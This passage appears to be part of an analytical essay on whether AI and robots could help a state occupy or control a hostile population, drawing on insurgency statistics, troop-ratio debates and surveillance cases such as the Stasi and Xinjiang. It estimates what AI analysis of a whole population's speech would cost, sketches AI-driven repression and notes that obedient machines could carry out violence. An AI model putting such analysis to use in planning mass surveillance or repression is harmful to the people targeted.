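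The table combines his data on strategies with the results from his later book, as given in the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013). The two cover slightly different sets of wars.

| Period | Stronger side won | Opposite approaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1990s | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Both trends fit the theory, but strategy explains only a small part of the rise in the weaker side's share of victories. Arreguín-Toft's figures imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 of 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of these. It also won about 36 of the other 148, where the theory favours the stronger side. The spread of opposite approaches alone would have raised the weaker side's share by about six percentage points, but the actual rise was almost 40.

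### Mechanised armies and local knowledge

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), blame the decline in states' success against insurgents mainly on mechanisation. Across 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, they found that armies with more soldiers per armoured vehicle were more likely to win. Soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles and are supplied from distant bases rarely meet local people, so they learn little about who the insurgents are. They then use force indiscriminately, which drives civilians to support the insurgents. An army of robots would be more mechanised than any in their data, so it would need another way to identify insurgents.

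The main challenge to their explanation is that politics changed too. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that colonial powers won in the 19th century because they had strong political will, little foreign opposition, local collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles. Their successors lost these advantages and could not have regained them by using fewer vehicles.

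*Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (2021) tests the mechanisation argument on Cyprus, where Britain fought the Greek Cypriot group EOKA from 1955 to 1959. Britain had almost 31,000 soldiers there by the end of 1956, about 4,800 police and no more than 60 light scout cars. EOKA had about 300 trained fighters and 750 helpers in villages. Yet Britain failed to win over Greek Cypriots or persuade them to inform on EOKA. EOKA murdered police officers and had spies in the force. Britain recruited replacements from the Turkish minority, few of whom spoke Greek.

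Lyall and Wilson classed Britain's campaign in Cyprus as highly mechanised because they counted the vehicles of the whole British army. This way of counting makes the pattern across 286 insurgencies less convincing, though one case can't overturn it. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, also found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, which is evidence against the claim that poor information leads to indiscriminate violence.

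### Afghanistan, Iraq, Germany and Japan

The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The United States then spent almost 20 years defending the new government, with about 100,000 troops in the country at the peak, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American forces were leaving.

Violence in Iraq fell sharply after the United States sent extra troops in 2007, partly because many Sunni fighters changed sides to work with the Americans. Three years after American troops left in 2011, the Islamic State group captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities. Saddam Hussein's regime never returned and Iraq continued to hold elections, but the United States could not control what happened after it removed the regime.

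The occupations of Germany and Japan after the Second World War went much better. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies, and occupying troops met almost no armed resistance. The United States had about 1.6 million troops in Germany when the war ended, but by mid-1946 it relied on a constabulary of fewer than 40,000 to keep order among the roughly 17 million people in its zone. In Japan it had roughly 350,000 troops for more than 70 million people, or about five per 1,000.

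These small numbers were enough because local people cooperated. Japan's emperor announced the surrender himself, and Japanese ministries carried out American orders. In western Germany, many former Nazi party members returned to their jobs as officials. People in both countries were exhausted by war, and many feared the Soviet Union more than the Americans. The United States also provided aid and promised self-government.

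An AI lead would not create these conditions. It might even make them less likely, because a quick victory with little destruction could leave a population that doesn't feel defeated and can still resist.

### Twenty security personnel per 1,000 people

A common rule is that an occupier needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, or 800,000 for a country of 40 million. If each soldier spent one year in three abroad, the occupation would require a total force of 2.4 million. The whole US military has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Local police can fill some of the posts, but only if they cooperate.

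The evidence for this ratio is weak. The RAND researcher James Quinlivan based it on just 13 cases, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016). A later US Army analysis of 42 insurgencies put the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000, or only 112,000 people for the same country, with more needed as violence increased. Analysts disagree partly because some count the whole country's population and others only that of the area with fighting, and because they differ on whether a stalemate is a success.

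The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents but warned that the right number depends on the situation, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). The 2013 and 2014 revisions of American doctrine dropped such benchmarks, according to *Small Wars Journal*. Britain had more than 60 soldiers and police per 1,000 people in Cyprus but could not win over the Greek Cypriots. The United States successfully occupied Japan with about five per 1,000.

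Robots could not fill 800,000 posts today. The humanoid robots that Denain and Rivière estimate were built worldwide in 2025 would fill only 2% of them, even if the robots could do the work. But an occupier might not need to replace soldiers one for one, since a camera or drone can watch a street without a patrol.

### How AI could replace soldiers and collaborators

Much of the work of controlling a population is gathering and sorting information. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 180,000 informers for 16 million people, or about 17 for every 1,000 people. AI could do much of this work for a tiny fraction of the cost. Suppose each of 40 million people speaks 16,000 words a day, and an AI model can analyse a million words of transcript for ten cents. Analysing everything they said would cost $64,000 a day, or about $23 million a year, though recording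 the conversations would be far harder than analysing them.

An occupier with this information would depend less on local informers, whom insurgents can frighten or kill. It could identify individual fighters instead of punishing whole villages, which would address the problem Lyall and Wilson describe. Drones could follow guerrillas to the forests and safe houses they need to survive. AI could also pay pensions, issue permits and answer complaints in the local language if officials refused to work.

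Using robots at checkpoints would reduce soldiers' deaths, and therefore the opposition at home that Mack considers decisive. Robots might also obey orders that soldiers would refuse. Automated mines and factories would make an occupier less vulnerable to strikes like the one in 1923, when workers in Germany's Ruhr region refused to mine coal for the French and Belgian occupiers.

This is a serious argument because it addresses the causes of past failures instead of relying on more firepower. But it depends on machines that can search a house, arrest someone in a crowd and repair a sabotaged water main. Such machines are much further from existing technology than software that can read every message.

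### Evidence from digital repression

Automated surveillance seems to help governments control their own populations. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

The Chinese region of Xinjiang is a harder test because many of its Uyghur inhabitants are hostile to the government. Leaked documents published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and that the authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. But the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a year, and the government sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families. Surveillance made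 repression more extensive without reducing the number of people who carried it out, though better robots could change that.

China also had advantages in Xinjiang that a foreign occupier would lack. It already controlled the identity registers, phone companies, courts and borders, and had many officials who spoke the local languages. In an invaded country, departing officials may destroy the records. Residents can smash cameras, leave their phones at home and use cash, and a neighbouring state can send them weapons or AI tools.

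GAO reported in 2012 that American forces in Afghanistan had collected fingerprints, iris scans or facial images from more than 1.1 million people by 2011 and used them to identify about 3,000 enemy fighters. The data helped them find individuals but didn't give Afghans a government they would fight to keep.

Israel's surveillance of Gaza shows another weakness. Before October 2023 Israel watched the territory from outside with cameras and sensors, backed by remotely operated guns. Hamas disabled some of this equipment with cheap drones at the start of its attack on 7 October. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the attack plan more than a year earlier, but officers thought Hamas couldn't carry it out.

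Good information may not save a government. The Stasi knew a lot about East Germany's opposition in 1989, but the regime collapsed after the protests grew, the Soviet Union declined to intervene and officials hesitated to use mass violence. Obedient machines could have carried out that violence without hesitation, so AI might change political control more by following orders than by watching people. That control could be extremely brutal.

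No state has yet ruled a hostile foreign population mainly with machines, so this evidence is indirect. It suggests that AI could greatly reduce the number of soldiers an occupier needs once the occupier has built registers, sensors and a robot police force. AI would help least in the first months, when the occupier has few of these and resistance may be forming.

### Control without occupation

A state that wants only a few decisions from another government may not need to occupy the country. In 1956 the United States forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt, partly by refusing to support the falling pound. Britain was an ally, though, and could comply without endangering its own government.

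Economic pressure works less often when the demand is larger. Cuba's government has survived an American embargo since the 1960s, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power through 12 years of sanctions. Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of the cases they studied at least partly successful, but the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of their claimed successes and accepted only five.

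A country that relied on foreign AI for its payments, hospitals and electricity grid would be more vulnerable than one that lost some of its trade. The supplier could cause severe damage within hours by cutting off the service. But switching off a hospital doesn't settle a land dispute or decide who polices a village, and it hurts people whose cooperation the supplier may want. If the supplier kept the services running, it could apply pressure more selectively, for example by denying loans to its opponents or delaying their permits. This would work only if the local government tolerated it or couldn't replace the service.

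Control from a distance therefore works best through local rulers who benefit from the arrangement, as it did in many colonial empires. The foreign state can leave them to collect taxes and keep order, and intervene only on the matters it cares about. But rulers who obey the foreign state too openly may lose popular support. The foreign state then has to loosen its demands, let the rulers fall, or send troops to save them.
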